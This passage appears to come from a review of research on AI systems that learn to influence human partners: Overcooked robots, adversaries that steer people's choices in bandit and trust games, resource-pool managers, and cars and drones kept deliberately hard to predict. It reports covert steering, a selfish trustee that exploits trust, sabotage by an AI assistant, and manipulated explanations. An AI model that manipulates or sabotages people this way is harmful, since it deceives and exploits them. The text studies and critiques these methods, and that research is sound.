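The update rule makes distribution shift worse. Some of the network's estimates for actions that nobody in the record took will be too high, and the rule tends to select those because it takes the maximum. The error then spreads to earlier states, just as the value of the delivery did. A program that learns online would eventually try the overvalued action and correct its estimate, but an offline program can't try it.

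Hong and colleagues dealt with this by using a method from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. For each recorded step, training tries to minimise

$$\Big(Q(s,a) - \big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big)^2 + \alpha\Big(\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a)\Big)$$

The squared term is the ordinary update, which pulls the Q-value of the recorded action towards its target. The term multiplied by $\alpha$ is a penalty that grows when other actions have higher Q-values than the recorded one.

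Suppose the recorded action has a Q-value of 10, four of the other five actions have 8, and the network's estimate for the last is 25. The logarithm in the penalty is close to the largest Q-value, so the penalty before multiplying by $\alpha$ is about $25 - 10 = 15$. If the estimate falls to 8, the penalty drops to about 0.5. Training could also reduce the penalty by raising the value of the recorded action, but the squared part limits this. As Levine and colleagues explain, the recorded values are held in place while the penalty lowers the others.

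Kumar and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the method does not overestimate the average value of the policy it learns, although it can still overestimate individual actions. They tested it on simulated mazes where reaching the goal required combining parts of different recorded runs. On two versions of a medium-sized maze, it scored 61 and 54 out of about 100, while a clone scored zero on both. These results show that stitching works in mazes, but a partner can be less predictable than a maze's walls because their response can depend on information missing from the record.

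The penalty also makes the program less inventive, because it lowers the rating of good actions that nobody tried in a similar situation along with bad ones. The records included people putting plates down, so the robot could learn the new step of leaving one where its partner would pick it up. If nobody had ever put anything on a counter, the program would have had no evidence that doing so was useful.

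### Results with real partners

Ten people played with the trained programs. Hong and colleagues collected 30 games of 400 steps for each floor plan and method. They compared conservative Q-learning with a program trained to imitate all the recorded games and another trained to imitate only the best ten. A third comparison program learned without human data by practising with other programs, an approach from *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021).

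Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game* gives the average scores on the altered tasks. Teams with the offline learner scored about 220 points on Human Deliver, around 50% more than with the next best method, and about 165 on Tomato Bonus, roughly double the next best score. The offline learner also beat both clones on the standard task, but by less. Hong and colleagues attribute the larger gap on the altered tasks to the poor play in the records, since the recorded players had not known the new rules.

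On Human Deliver, the robot left a plate beside its busy partner. Science News reports that people in the recorded games had put plates down and picked them up, but never to pass one to a partner this way.

### Whether influence raised the scores

The plate episode is good evidence that the robot had learned something nobody had demonstrated. The partner gave up what they were doing to take the plate, which suggests that the plate changed their next action. But this is one episode, and a higher average score does not measure how often the robot influenced its partners. A score of 220 on Human Deliver could come from eleven soups delivered by the robot, or from five or six delivered by its partner.

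The offline learner had another advantage over the clones because it trained on the rescored games. The ordinary clone didn't use rewards, and the filtered clone used them only to select ten games. A program that had learned that its partner's deliveries were worth double could have improved its score just by cooking and never serving. On Tomato Bonus, it could have passed only tomatoes across the counter. Both strategies would change what the partner did, but neither is as subtle as the plate move. Measuring the value of the subtler moves would require comparing the robot with a program that had the same reward information but used only these simpler strategies.

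The standard task had no hidden bonus, so something else must explain the offline learner's higher score there. It may have influenced its partners or wasted fewer of its own steps.

If the robot gradually leads its partner to play better, the team should earn more points in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100. But it will also earn more because games start slowly, so the increase alone doesn't show that the robot influenced its partner. Every game starts with empty pots, and the first soup needs three ingredients and 20 steps of cooking before anyone can serve it. Suppose a team delivers its first soup at step 60 and another every 30 steps after that, at 20 points each. It will deliver two soups in the first 100 steps and three in the last 100, so its score will rise from 40 to 60 even though neither player has changed how they play.

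All the teams start with empty pots, so comparing the robot's gain with the clones' gain over the same periods would remove much of this effect. Any remaining difference could still come from people learning how their partner moves, as they did with the self-play programs in Carroll and colleagues' study. In that case the robot would have influenced people in the broad sense, but the difference would not show that it had learned to steer them.

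People may also change their role when no program has learned to make them do so. In an experiment reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026), 23 people each played 20 kitchen games with a self-play program. The program's policy stayed the same, but over time the people delivered a larger share of the soups. The teams' scores did not change significantly. On Human Deliver, the same shift would have earned extra points. It should have helped the comparison programs too, so it can't easily explain the whole gap. Still, a rise in human deliveries is weak evidence on its own that a program influenced its partner.

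Hong and colleagues withheld the scoring rule to make their participants play suboptimally. Their experiment therefore tests whether a robot can make up for missing information, but provides little evidence about whether it could correct a bias such as impatience. The participants may also have worked out the rule themselves. Overcooked experiments often display a running score, as in McDonald and Gonzalez's study and *CooT* (2025). If Hong and colleagues' participants saw one, a jump of 40 points after their own delivery would have been a strong hint. A robot that got its partner to deliver once could then have benefited from the partner's own reasoning for the rest of the game.

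The small number of participants is more of a problem for how widely the result applies than for the size of the gap. Gaps of 50% and 100% are large, and chance seems unlikely to explain both, even with only ten people. But the 30 games are not independent tests, because each person brings the same habits to every game. Ten people are also too few to estimate well how many others would ignore the plate. Carroll and colleagues' kitchen study had 60 participants. Hong and colleagues used the same ten people in their second experiment, where the robot also tracked its partner's strategy.

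Stefanos Nikolaidis, a roboticist at the University of Southern California who was not involved in the study, told Science News that he wished the researchers had better documented the behaviour in the training data and how their method changed what people did. Hong and colleagues could provide some of this just by counting hand-offs and noting who delivered each soup, both in the original records and in the games with each program. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) defines a hand-off in the kitchen as one player dropping an item and another picking it up shortly afterwards.

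*Beyond Partner Diversity* also shows why such a count should not become the training goal. When the researchers gave programs a bonus for each hand-off, the results varied widely between training runs. They preferred to reward actions that made a useful response from a teammate more likely, which could include putting an ingredient in a pot or changing roles.

An experiment could measure that likelihood with real partners. Each time the robot was about to leave a plate, researchers could choose at random, with equal odds, whether it left the plate or kept hold of it. The difference in how often the partner served the soup would be the effect of leaving the plate, and would not depend on how quickly the first soup cooked or how much the partner already liked serving.

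## Training against a simulated person built from data

Hong and colleagues' robot learned from records without a separate model of its partner. A designer can also use records to fit a program that predicts what people will do next, then let a learning system practise with that program as often as it needs to. The system meets real people only after it is finished. Carroll and colleagues trained their kitchen robot this way, and later researchers used the method in experiments designed to steer people's choices.

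A simulated person is most useful when the system needs a long sequence of actions that nobody in the record tried. Offline learning can join fragments of recorded games, but it has to lower its estimates of how well untried actions would work. With a simulated person, the system can try a whole strategy and get a predicted response at every step. The designer can also reuse the simulated person for a different goal, or see what the system has learned by watching it play against the simulated person. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan give being able to watch the system play as an advantage over offline learning.

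Learning directly from recorded data makes more sense when the task itself is hard to simulate, as on a busy road, or when there are too few records to predict how people respond. Distribution shift remains a problem with a simulated person, because the learning system can't identify which of the model's predictions the data doesn't support.

### Fitting the network

The simulated person is usually a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) showed how to fit one in *Models that learn how humans learn*. On each trial, the network takes in the person's last action and reward, updates its memory, and gives a probability for each possible next action. As in other behaviour cloning, training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the negative log-likelihood of people's actual choices, the measure Binz and colleagues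 used to score Centaur. To stop the network from memorising its participants, the researchers ended training early and tested it on people whose data they had left out.

The data came from 101 people, two thirds of whom had depression or bipolar disorder. The participants pressed one of two buttons to win snacks, and the better button changed from time to time. Healthy people and those with depression were less likely to repeat a press after winning a snack than after winning nothing. Standard Q-learning models cannot reproduce this pattern, because in them a reward always raises the value of the action that earned it. The network learned the pattern from the data and predicted the choices of participants left out of its training better than any of the hand-built models, including one designed to allow for this effect. When the network did the task itself, it favoured the better button, though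 less strongly than people did.

### Steering choices on a fixed budget

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan used networks of this kind to train "adversaries", programs that learn to push people towards a chosen behaviour. One task came from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which launched a competition to compare psychological principles with quantitative models as ways of influencing choice. A participant picks the left or right square 100 times, and a smiling or sad face shows whether the pick earned a reward. Before each pick, the adversary decides whether each square will give a reward. The adversary earns its own reward when the participant picks one "target" square.

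The adversary has to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. Someone who picked the same square every time would therefore collect 25 rewards, whichever square it was. Once a square has had 25 rewards, the program allows no more. If the game is about to end, it forces any remaining rewards onto the last trials.

The researchers fitted a network to the choices of 484 people, froze it, and trained the adversary against it. The adversary could read the network's memory, which summarises a player's history. During the real experiment, the network updated its memory with each participant's actual choices, so the adversary could adapt to the individual.

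The 157 participants picked the target square 70% of the time on average, compared with 76.4% in simulation. Measured from an even split of 50%, the effect on real people was about three quarters as large as the simulated effect.

In simulated games, the adversary often began by steadily rewarding choices of the target square. Once the player had settled on that square, the adversary assigned the other square's rewards to trials where the player was unlikely to pick it, so the player mostly didn't see them. The adversary then rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to keep the player choosing it and saved rewards for later. If the player picked the other square, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while.

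These tactics depended on having a good model of people. An adversary trained against a Q-learning program got that program to pick the target 73.4% of the time, but got the network fitted to people to pick it only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained against that network reached 55.2% against the Q-learning program. *Learning to Lie* (2025) also compared human models, using an AI assistant that began to sabotage its team after ten rounds. Sabotage planned with a model fitted to data significantly lowered the scores of 13 teams, while sabotage planned with a hand-made cognitive model had no statistically significant effect on 12 others. The samples are small, and the harm was measured against a projection from only ten rounds.

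In another of Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan's tasks, participants pressed the space bar when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The rare shape appeared on 35 of 350 trials. The adversary controlled only which trials those were, and received no feedback on the participant's performance. It was trained against a network fitted to data from 770 people, then tested on 139 new people, who made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. It placed more of the rare shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to slip, but still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more alert. The analysis excluded anyone with 32 or more errors, so if the adversary pushed some people over that limit, the true effect was larger.

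The last task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units and sends some to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns any share of it. The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The researchers fitted the network to the choices of 232 people who had received random repayments, then trained two adversaries against it. One learned to maximise its own earnings. The other received only a penalty at the end of the game, equal to the gap between the two players' totals, so it learned to make the outcome fair.

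The selfish adversary repaid generously in early rounds to win trust, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Against 209 people, it earned significantly more than random repayments or the fair adversary did. In games with 155 people, the fair adversary left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings. It also had to build trust first, because no repayment can make a round fair if the investor sends too little. If the investor sends 10 of their 20 units, the trustee gets 30 and can return a third, leaving each player with 20. If the investor sends only 4, they keep 16 while the trustee gets at most 12. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than in simulation.

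### Sustaining a shared pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, trained a system to help a group. Four players share a pool of 200 units. In each round, a manager divides units from the pool among the players, and each player decides how much to send back and keeps the rest as earnings. The units sent back grow by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200.

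If each player receives 50 units and keeps 29% of them, the pool refills completely, and everyone can earn about 14 units per round indefinitely. If they all keep everything, they earn 50 each and the game ends. A player who keeps everything while the others send units back earns more than they do, at least for a while.

The researchers compared their system with simple rules of the form

$$e_{i,t} = w\,\frac{R_t}{4} + (1-w)\,R_t\,\frac{c_{i,t-1}}{\sum_j c_{j,t-1}}$$

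where $e_{i,t}$ is what player $i$ receives in round $t$, $R_t$ is the pool, and $c_{i,t-1}$ is what the player sent back in the previous round. With $w=1$ everyone gets an equal share, which rewards free riders. With $w=0$ each share is proportional to what the player sent back, so anyone who sends back nothing even once gets nothing from then on. A mixed rule used $w=0.5$.

Koster and colleagues built the simulated players by fitting recurrent networks to data from 537 games. Some of these games used random divisions of the pool or an early prototype of the learned manager, so the data were not limited to sensible rules. They then trained the manager to maximise the simulated players' total earnings over 40 rounds.

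The test used 160 new groups, 40 for each manager. The learned manager produced about 150% more earnings than the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules, and shared them more evenly. Its Gini coefficient, where 0 means complete equality, was just over 0.2, compared with almost 0.4 for the proportional rule. The pool lasted to the final round about equally often, in 65% of games under the learned manager and 60% under the proportional rule. More than half of the surviving games under the learned manager still had all four players, compared with none under the proportional rule.

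The learned manager shared more equally when the pool was full and favoured reliable contributors when it was low. It cut off players who sent nothing back, typically for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. Koster and colleagues expressed the main idea as a readable rule, $w = (R/200)^{22}$. With 200 units in the pool, $w$ is 1 and everyone gets an equal share. At 190 units $w$ is about 0.32, and at 150 it is close to zero, so the rule is almost purely proportional.

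In a second experiment, this rule produced about as much as the learned manager and shared it more evenly. Players in a later experiment preferred the rule to a retrained manager, calling it fairer and easier to understand, although the retrained manager earned them more. This comparison slightly favors the rule, because the researchers explained how the rule worked but told players only the learned manager's objective. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, also turned records into explicit principles. They drew three principles from 3,456 encounters between a pedestrian and a driver in a simple game and built them into an AI player. In live games with people, the AI scored 43% higher than pairs of people did.

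### The same method with opposite aims

The bandit adversary and the pool manager were trained in much the same way, but with different rewards. The selfish trustee and the pool manager both used generosity to draw people in, but the trustee then took their money, while the manager's players ended up with more.

Another difference is whether the influence depends on hiding something. The bandit adversary would probably have much less influence if participants could see the rewards it had placed on the other square. The readable pool rule worked on people who had been given a full explanation of it. A designer could roughly test for this difference by explaining a system's method to some participants and checking whether it still influences them.

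A system meant to help people can still influence them without being open about it. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) modelled how people respond to an AI's recommendations and explanations, then altered the explanations but not the recommendations. Explanations altered to make people's decisions less fair to particular groups did so significantly in three of four tasks, and those altered to improve accuracy also succeeded in three of the four. In both cases, people rated the altered explanations as no less transparent or useful than ordinary ones.

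Fitted networks may also help to detect steering. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to behaviour in the bandit and go/no-go tasks, and found that a person's earlier choices partly predicted how susceptible they would be to steering. They propose fitting such networks to users' activity logs and flagging unusual drift.

### Exploiting errors in the simulated person

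A learning system searches for whatever earns the most reward from the simulated person, and some of the strategies it finds will score well only because the simulation is wrong. Suppose it compares 100 strategies that would each earn 10 points with real people. The simulation's scores are right on average, but each is off by a random amount, typically about 2 points in either direction. The highest score will be about 15 on average, because the search selects the strategy with the largest overestimate, but that strategy will still earn 10 with real people. With 10,000 strategies, the highest score will be nearly 18.

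Systematic errors are worse, because a system can learn a strategy that depends on them. The clones in Carroll and colleagues' kitchen sometimes got stuck walking into their partner. A robot trained with such a clone might learn to hold it in place by standing still, but a person would walk around the robot. Hu, Wu and colleagues warn in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) that such strategies can confuse people so much that they give up on the task.

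The usual sign of exploitation is a system that does better in simulation than with people, as the bandit adversary did. But the gap can have other causes, and Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan suggest that their new participants may have differed from the people whose data trained the model. Testing how well the model predicts new people under an ordinary reward schedule can help separate the two explanations. If it predicts them well there and fails only with the trained adversary, exploitation is the more likely cause. Koster and colleagues' simulated players passed a similar test, closely matching new groups under both the simple rules and the learned manager. The prototype games in the players' training data may have helped.

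Designers can discourage exploitation by keeping the system close to how people behave. Hu and colleagues did this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints about cards they cannot see themselves. When their program updates its Q-values, it picks the next action by maximising

$$Q(s,a) + \lambda \log \pi_{\text{BC}}(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_{\text{BC}}$ is a clone of human players and $\lambda$ sets how much human habits count. Suppose a normal move has a Q-value of 10 and people make it half the time, while a strange one has 10.5 and people make it once in a thousand. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the scores are about 9.9 and 9.8, so the normal move wins. A strange move worth 12 would still beat it. Hu and colleagues also trained with simulated players of varied skill, and had the program look ahead during real games to avoid serious blunders. With expert partners,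 it did better than a program trained in the ordinary way against a clone.

Like the penalty in conservative Q-learning, this approach may rule out good moves that people rarely make, such as leaving a plate beside a busy partner.

Making the simulated people more varied and basing them on real behaviour also help. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), agents that practised with a very predictable simulated user first improved and then got worse when tested with a different one, while agents that practised with a more random user maintained their performance. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested chat assistants with 283 people. An assistant trained with a language model playing the user earned more reward in training, but people preferred it to the untrained version only 51% of the time. Training with a simulator fitted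 to real users' messages raised this to 58%.

Testing a system on simulated people it did not encounter in training takes few resources and can catch exploitation early. In Suh and colleagues' study, this check revealed the same weakness as the test with real users. *MIMESIS* (2026) ran the check with nine simulated users. The check could still miss an error that all the simulators share.

Designers can also test the system on people, add the new records and fit the model again. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan propose repeating this until people respond as intended, and conjecture that the process will often converge. Koster and colleagues did this once, refitting their simulated players to 990 games and training a new manager. The new manager earned significantly more than the readable rule, which the original manager had only matched. But the new test used twice as many groups, which makes a small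 difference easier to detect, and the refitted networks were larger. The two managers were not compared directly, so it is hard to say how much the new records contributed.

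## Changing a person's strategy, and what happens when they adapt

People change how they act in response to the system they work with, sometimes within a single game. Suppose a robot has been standing between its partner and the onions, and the partner has just decided to fetch tomatoes from now on. At first the kitchen looks the same as before, with the partner empty-handed in the middle of the floor. A policy that depends only on the current state can't tell these two situations apart, so the robot will either stop blocking too early or continue after blocking no longer helps. The partner's last few moves would show which situation the robot is in. In their second experiment, Hong and colleagues used such moves to estimate the partner's latent strategy, and made that estimate an input to the robot's policy.

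### Strategies that change between rounds

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, had already done this for games played in rounds. They assumed that an opponent keeps one strategy for a whole round and may choose another before the next. Their program uses two neural networks. An *encoder* turns the record of the previous round, $\tau^{i-1}$, into a short list of numbers $z^i$ that stands for the opponent's strategy in round $i$. A *decoder* then uses $z^i$ to predict what will happen at each step of the new round. Training adjusts both networks to maximise

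$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \log p\big(s^i_{t+1}, r^i_t \mid s^i_t, a^i_t, \tau^{i-1}\big)$$

where $s$, $a$ and $r$ are the program's states, actions and rewards. Nobody has to label the strategies. The numbers in $z$ come to describe the opponent because the opponent's plans affect what happens to the program, so information about those plans improves the predictions.

The program's policy depends on $z$ as well as on the state, and it learns to maximise reward over all future rounds. Influencing the opponent can increase that reward, because the program's actions in one round affect the strategy it will face in the next. In one simulation, the program chased a hidden target around a circle. The target moved one way if the program finished the round inside the circle and the other way if it finished outside. A version that considered only the current round followed the target accurately wherever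 it went. The full version learned to stop short or overshoot, which kept the target moving back and forth near the program's starting point.

Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from the spot the blocker had last defended. A blocker trained without a model of strategy saved 44% of the last 100 shots, while one trained with the new method saved 91%. The blocker earned a bonus for saves on the left, and it got the striker to aim left 41% of the time. The striker never aimed at the same spot twice in a row, so the blocker could have gotten it to aim left at most about half the time.

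The influencing version was too brittle to test properly against people, because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when human shots were less precise than the robot's. Xie and colleagues instead tested the version that ignored future rounds. That version saved 29 of 40 shots from a human expert, compared with 18 of 40 for the blocker with no model of strategy. This is some evidence that a program can track a person's strategy, but it doesn't show that a program can change that strategy.

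People also differ in how they respond to the same robot. One person moves away from wherever it went last time, another copies it, and a third ignores it. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) had their program estimate both a person's strategy and the rule by which the person changes it. The program learned to play tag from scratch over 15,000 rounds with 22 people, and caught them 37% more often than Xie and colleagues' method did. It started each round near the top of a circle, so it benefited when people hid in the upper half. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often than they did with the older method.

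That is evidence of influence on real people, though the rules of the game may have made it easier. In early trials everyone escaped by running to the opposite side of the circle, so Parekh and Losey limited each move to a quarter of the circle. Also, few designers could ask people for 15,000 practice rounds. *RILI* (2022), an earlier paper on the same method, reports that a robot arm trained beforehand learned to influence people within 35 interactions, but the researchers had assigned each participant one of three ways to respond.

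### Following a strategy during a game

In a kitchen, a partner can change plans at any moment, so Hong and colleagues estimate the strategy at every step. Their encoder $f$ takes in the recent history $h$ and produces a probability distribution over $z$. The training objective, as they first present it, is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log d(s' \mid s, a, z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(z \mid h)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\big]$$

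The first term rewards the decoder $d$ for predicting the next state $s'$. The second discourages abrupt changes in the estimated strategy by penalizing the distance between the new estimate and $p_0$, the estimate from the previous step. Xie and colleagues did not need this penalty because their opponents never changed strategy during a round.

Suppose that $z$ is a single number and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The penalty is then half the square of the change in the estimate, so a jump of 3 has a penalty of 4.5, while three steps of 1 have a total penalty of 1.5. If a jump of 3 would raise the predicted probability of each of the partner's next moves from 0.1 to 0.6, it would add about 1.8 to the first term per move. That is less than the jump's penalty after one surprising move, but more after three in a row, which add about 5.4. Training therefore favours an encoder that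 treats a single sidestep as noise and a consistent run of moves as a change of plan.

The version they built is simpler. The partner's strategy affects only a small part of the next state, the partner's position, so it adds little to a prediction of the whole state. Their decoder instead predicts which of the six actions the partner will take. The encoder is a recurrent network that reads the last four states and produces eight numbers. Conservative Q-learning then estimates $Q(s,a,z)$, so blocking the path to the onions can have a high value when $z$ suggests that the partner is heading there and a low value otherwise.

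Four states can show that someone is walking towards the onions, but are hardly enough to show whether that person has given up on onions for good. The paper's "strategy" may therefore be closer to an immediate intention. The robot can use this intention to decide when to block, but inferring it doesn't show that the robot has changed anyone's habits.

### Blocking the onions

The experiment used two floor plans, Open Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, in which players can get in each other's way. Soup made only from tomatoes earned double. For each floor plan, Hong and colleagues recorded 20 games between people, each lasting 1,200 steps. They told one player about the bonus and told the other only that some information was missing. This gave the informed player, whose role the robot would later take, a reason to try to steer the other.

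These records therefore probably contain attempts at influence, unlike the games from which the plate manoeuvre was learned. Hong and colleagues were testing whether a program could adapt its influence to its partner, and they leave open whether it could invent a tactic and adapt it at the same time. The uninformed players also had a reason to look for hints in their partner's actions. Someone who does not suspect that they lack information might walk around the robot.

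Hong and colleagues compared five programs. The same ten people as in the first experiment played with the programs, in games of 400 steps. In one game with a human partner, the robot stood in the way when its partner went for the onions, then returned to its own work once the partner appeared to be heading for the tomatoes.

| Program | What it uses to choose an action | Score with human partners |
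|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The current state | Far below the programs with memory or a latent strategy |
| Offline reinforcement learning | The current state | Far below the programs with memory or a latent strategy |
| Offline version of Xie and colleagues' method | The state, and a strategy estimated once every few steps | Far below the program with a latent strategy |
| Offline learning with memory | The current state and recent states | Noticeably below the program with a latent strategy |
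| Offline learning with a latent strategy | The state, and a strategy estimated at every step | Highest |

The program with memory is the most useful comparison because it had the same information as the winner but no separate task of predicting the partner. It therefore had to learn from rewards alone what the recent states implied. Hong and colleagues suggest that training works better when a program learns about people separately from learning to influence them. This is plausible with so few games, because twenty games contain 24,000 steps, each with a partner's action to predict, but far fewer soups.

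To test whether the latent-strategy program had scored highest simply because it was better at cooking, Hong and colleagues paired every program with a scripted partner that always fetched onions, whatever the robot did. All the programs then scored about the same, so the latent-strategy program's advantage depended on having a partner who could respond to it.

But the scripted partner also differs from a person in that it always uses onions. People may switch between onions and tomatoes for their own reasons, and a program can adapt to the switch without having influenced them. A stricter control would use a scripted partner that switches ingredients on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the robot does. If the program's whole advantage comes from influence, it should disappear with that partner too.

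Hong and colleagues also point out that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps than in the first 100, but part of that difference again comes from the pots starting empty. A more direct test would be to count what partners fetched after the robot had stepped aside. If they kept choosing tomatoes when the path to the onions was open, the robot had changed their strategy.

*Beyond Partner Diversity* applies a similar idea to whole teams and trains without human data. A network estimates how closely recent play resembles that of each of a set of simulated teams with known scores. The robot earns a bonus when play becomes more like that of the better teams. Suppose play looks 70% like a team rated 0.4 and 30% like one rated 0.9, for an average of 0.55. If the proportions shift to 20% and 80%, the average rises to 0.80 and the bonus is 0.25. The robot earns this bonus whether or not it caused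 the shift. In a study with 30 participants, where two people worked with one robot, this method did better than competing methods.

### Influence that wears off

Games of 400 steps are too short to show whether influence lasts. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses kitchen games of 2,400 steps, or four minutes, partly to see how teams adapt during play. Evidence about longer periods is scarce. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, finds only seven works on genuinely mutual adaptation and almost none that measure whether adapting improves teamwork over time.

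In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2022), Sagheb, Mun and colleagues had people share a simulated road with an autonomous car. The car used the leader-follower method of Sadigh and colleagues, which assumes that a person always responds to the same manoeuvre in the same way. It earned reward for slowing drivers down, while the drivers earned points for getting further along the road. Each participant met the same car 12 times on a highway, 12 times at an intersection and 12 times at a roundabout.

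The 45 online participants watched the start of each encounter and then chose whether to yield or pass. They passed significantly more often in the last encounter than in the first, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded to begin with. Another ten people drove with a steering wheel and pedals, and by the end they got significantly further along the road in all three settings. The paper's test statistic implies that the average change was about 1.1 times its standard deviation, a large effect. These drivers had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so better driving skills probably don't explain the improvement. They had learned to anticipate the car and get around it.

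People in the driving study also had good reason to stop yielding, since yielding lost them points. A kitchen partner who works out why the robot keeps blocking the onions might go along with it, because tomato soup earns points for both players. The driving study therefore shows that influence can fade when people's interests conflict with the robot's, but it is weaker evidence about whether helpful influence fades too.

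### Modelling how people adapt

In their 2025 paper, Sagheb and colleagues argue that the car failed because its model of the driver was fixed. They replace it with a model that has two hidden parts:

$$a_H^t = \pi_H(s^t, z^t)$$

$$z^{t+1} = g_s(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, z^t, \phi^t)$$

$$\phi^{t+1} = g_l(s^t, a_R^t, a_H^t, \phi^t)$$

Here $a_R$ and $a_H$ are the robot's and the person's actions. The strategy $z$ might be cautious or aggressive driving. The new variable $\phi$ stands for the rules the person follows when changing strategy, such as "become cautious when the car cuts in". The function $g_s$ describes how the strategy changes, and $g_l$ describes how the rules change after many encounters. Xie and colleagues keep $\phi$ constant, while Parekh and Losey let it shift at random. In the new model, the robot's behaviour can change $\phi$.

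The robot cannot observe $z$ or $\phi$, so it keeps a probability distribution over both and updates it after each of the person's actions. It then plans for the total reward over many encounters, including the effect of its current manoeuvre on how the person will respond in later ones.

One of the paper's simulated drivers starts out cautious but becomes aggressive if the car has merged in front in more than three of the last six encounters. A car with a fixed model merges every time and soon provokes the driver. A car programmed with the driver's rule could merge every other time without ever provoking the driver. Over 100 encounters, the car with the new model slowed simulated drivers more than the car with the fixed model and had fewer collisions. However, its model already included the two ways the simulated driver could behave, and nobody can give a robot such a list for real people.

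Planning with this model also takes a great deal of computation, and exact solutions become impossible as the number of variables grows. For a study with a real drone, Sagheb and colleagues used a shortcut. They assumed that people try to work out what the drone wants, and gave the drone a bonus for keeping them unsure:

$$R = \lambda\,\mathcal{H}(\phi^{t+1}) + \sum_{s} r_R(s)$$

The sum is the drone's ordinary reward for crossing the room quickly without collisions. Here $\phi$ is the person's belief about the drone's reward, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of that belief, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. The entropy is 0.69 if someone thinks it equally likely that the drone will or won't try to avoid them, and 0.33 if they are 90% sure that it will. The drone therefore gets a larger bonus when people are less certain whether it will get out of their way. In practice, it switched at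 random between yielding early and yielding only when someone came close.

Eleven people walked back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while the drone crossed their path. Each person met this drone 25 times and a drone with the fixed model 25 times. The fixed-model drone spent significantly more time backing up to let people through. The test statistic implies a fairly large difference of about 0.7 standard deviations per crossing. But the test treats 328 pairs of crossings as independent, although they came from 11 people. That count also doesn't match the design, since 25 crossings per person would make only 275 pairs.

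How much the drone backed up is also a flawed measure of influence. A drone that sometimes waits until a person is very close before it yields may back up less even if nobody changes how they walk. Measuring how often people stopped or slowed down would have distinguished this effect from a change in how people walked. The study also did not clearly show influence fading. The fixed-model drone backed up more in its last eight crossings than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant.

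The driving study is better evidence. Twenty people drove alongside three versions of the car, meeting each version 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. One car used the fixed model, another used the same model but with random noise added to its movements, and the third planned with the model of how people adapt. The third car held drivers back significantly more than either of the others in both settings. It also had fewer collisions at the intersection, but about as many as the noisy car on the highway.

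Sagheb and colleagues do not report standardised effect sizes, but their statistics allow an estimate of *partial eta squared*, the share of the variation that the choice of car accounts for once other known differences are set aside. It was about 14% on the highway and 4% at the intersection for the distance drivers covered, and about 3% in both settings for the car's reward. These effects are modest, and the tests again treat each person's 30 encounters as if they came from different people. The tests also compare averages over all the encounters, so the claim that only the third car kept its influence to the end rests mainly on plots and example drives.

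### The cost of being hard to predict

Participants in the driving study rated the third car as the hardest to predict, even harder than the car with random noise, perhaps because small wobbles do not hide where a car is going. They also felt that they had changed their own driving more because of the third car. It is therefore hard to say how much of the third car's success came from a better model of people and how much from participants' inability to anticipate it.

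The 2022 paper had proposed unpredictability itself as the remedy. It tested three ways to make a simulated car unpredictable: adding random noise, seeking out unfamiliar situations, and keeping people unsure of the car's aims. Keeping people unsure slowed all five types of simulated driver more than either noise or the unmodified method did. The drone used the same method, and the 2025 paper presents the drone results again under a different name. The 2022 paper acknowledges that such robots may mislead people. That would count heavily against them if manipulation is defined by covertness, since the influence depends on people not knowing what the robot is trying to do.

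There is a reasonable case for some influence of this kind. If a car always gives way, other drivers learn never to let it in, and it may then be unable to merge at all. But the car does not have to hide its aims to avoid this. It could be consistently firm, and drivers who learned to predict it would learn that it does not always back down.

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023), in *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, studied robots that shared a goal with a person but differed in ability, such as an arm that could lift any block and one that could lift only small ones. A transparent robot chose actions that revealed which kind it was, while an opaque one did not. In simulations, opacity was more often the best policy when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly. Transparency became better in longer interactions, because revealing the robot's abilities took time and a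 longer interaction left more time to benefit from it.

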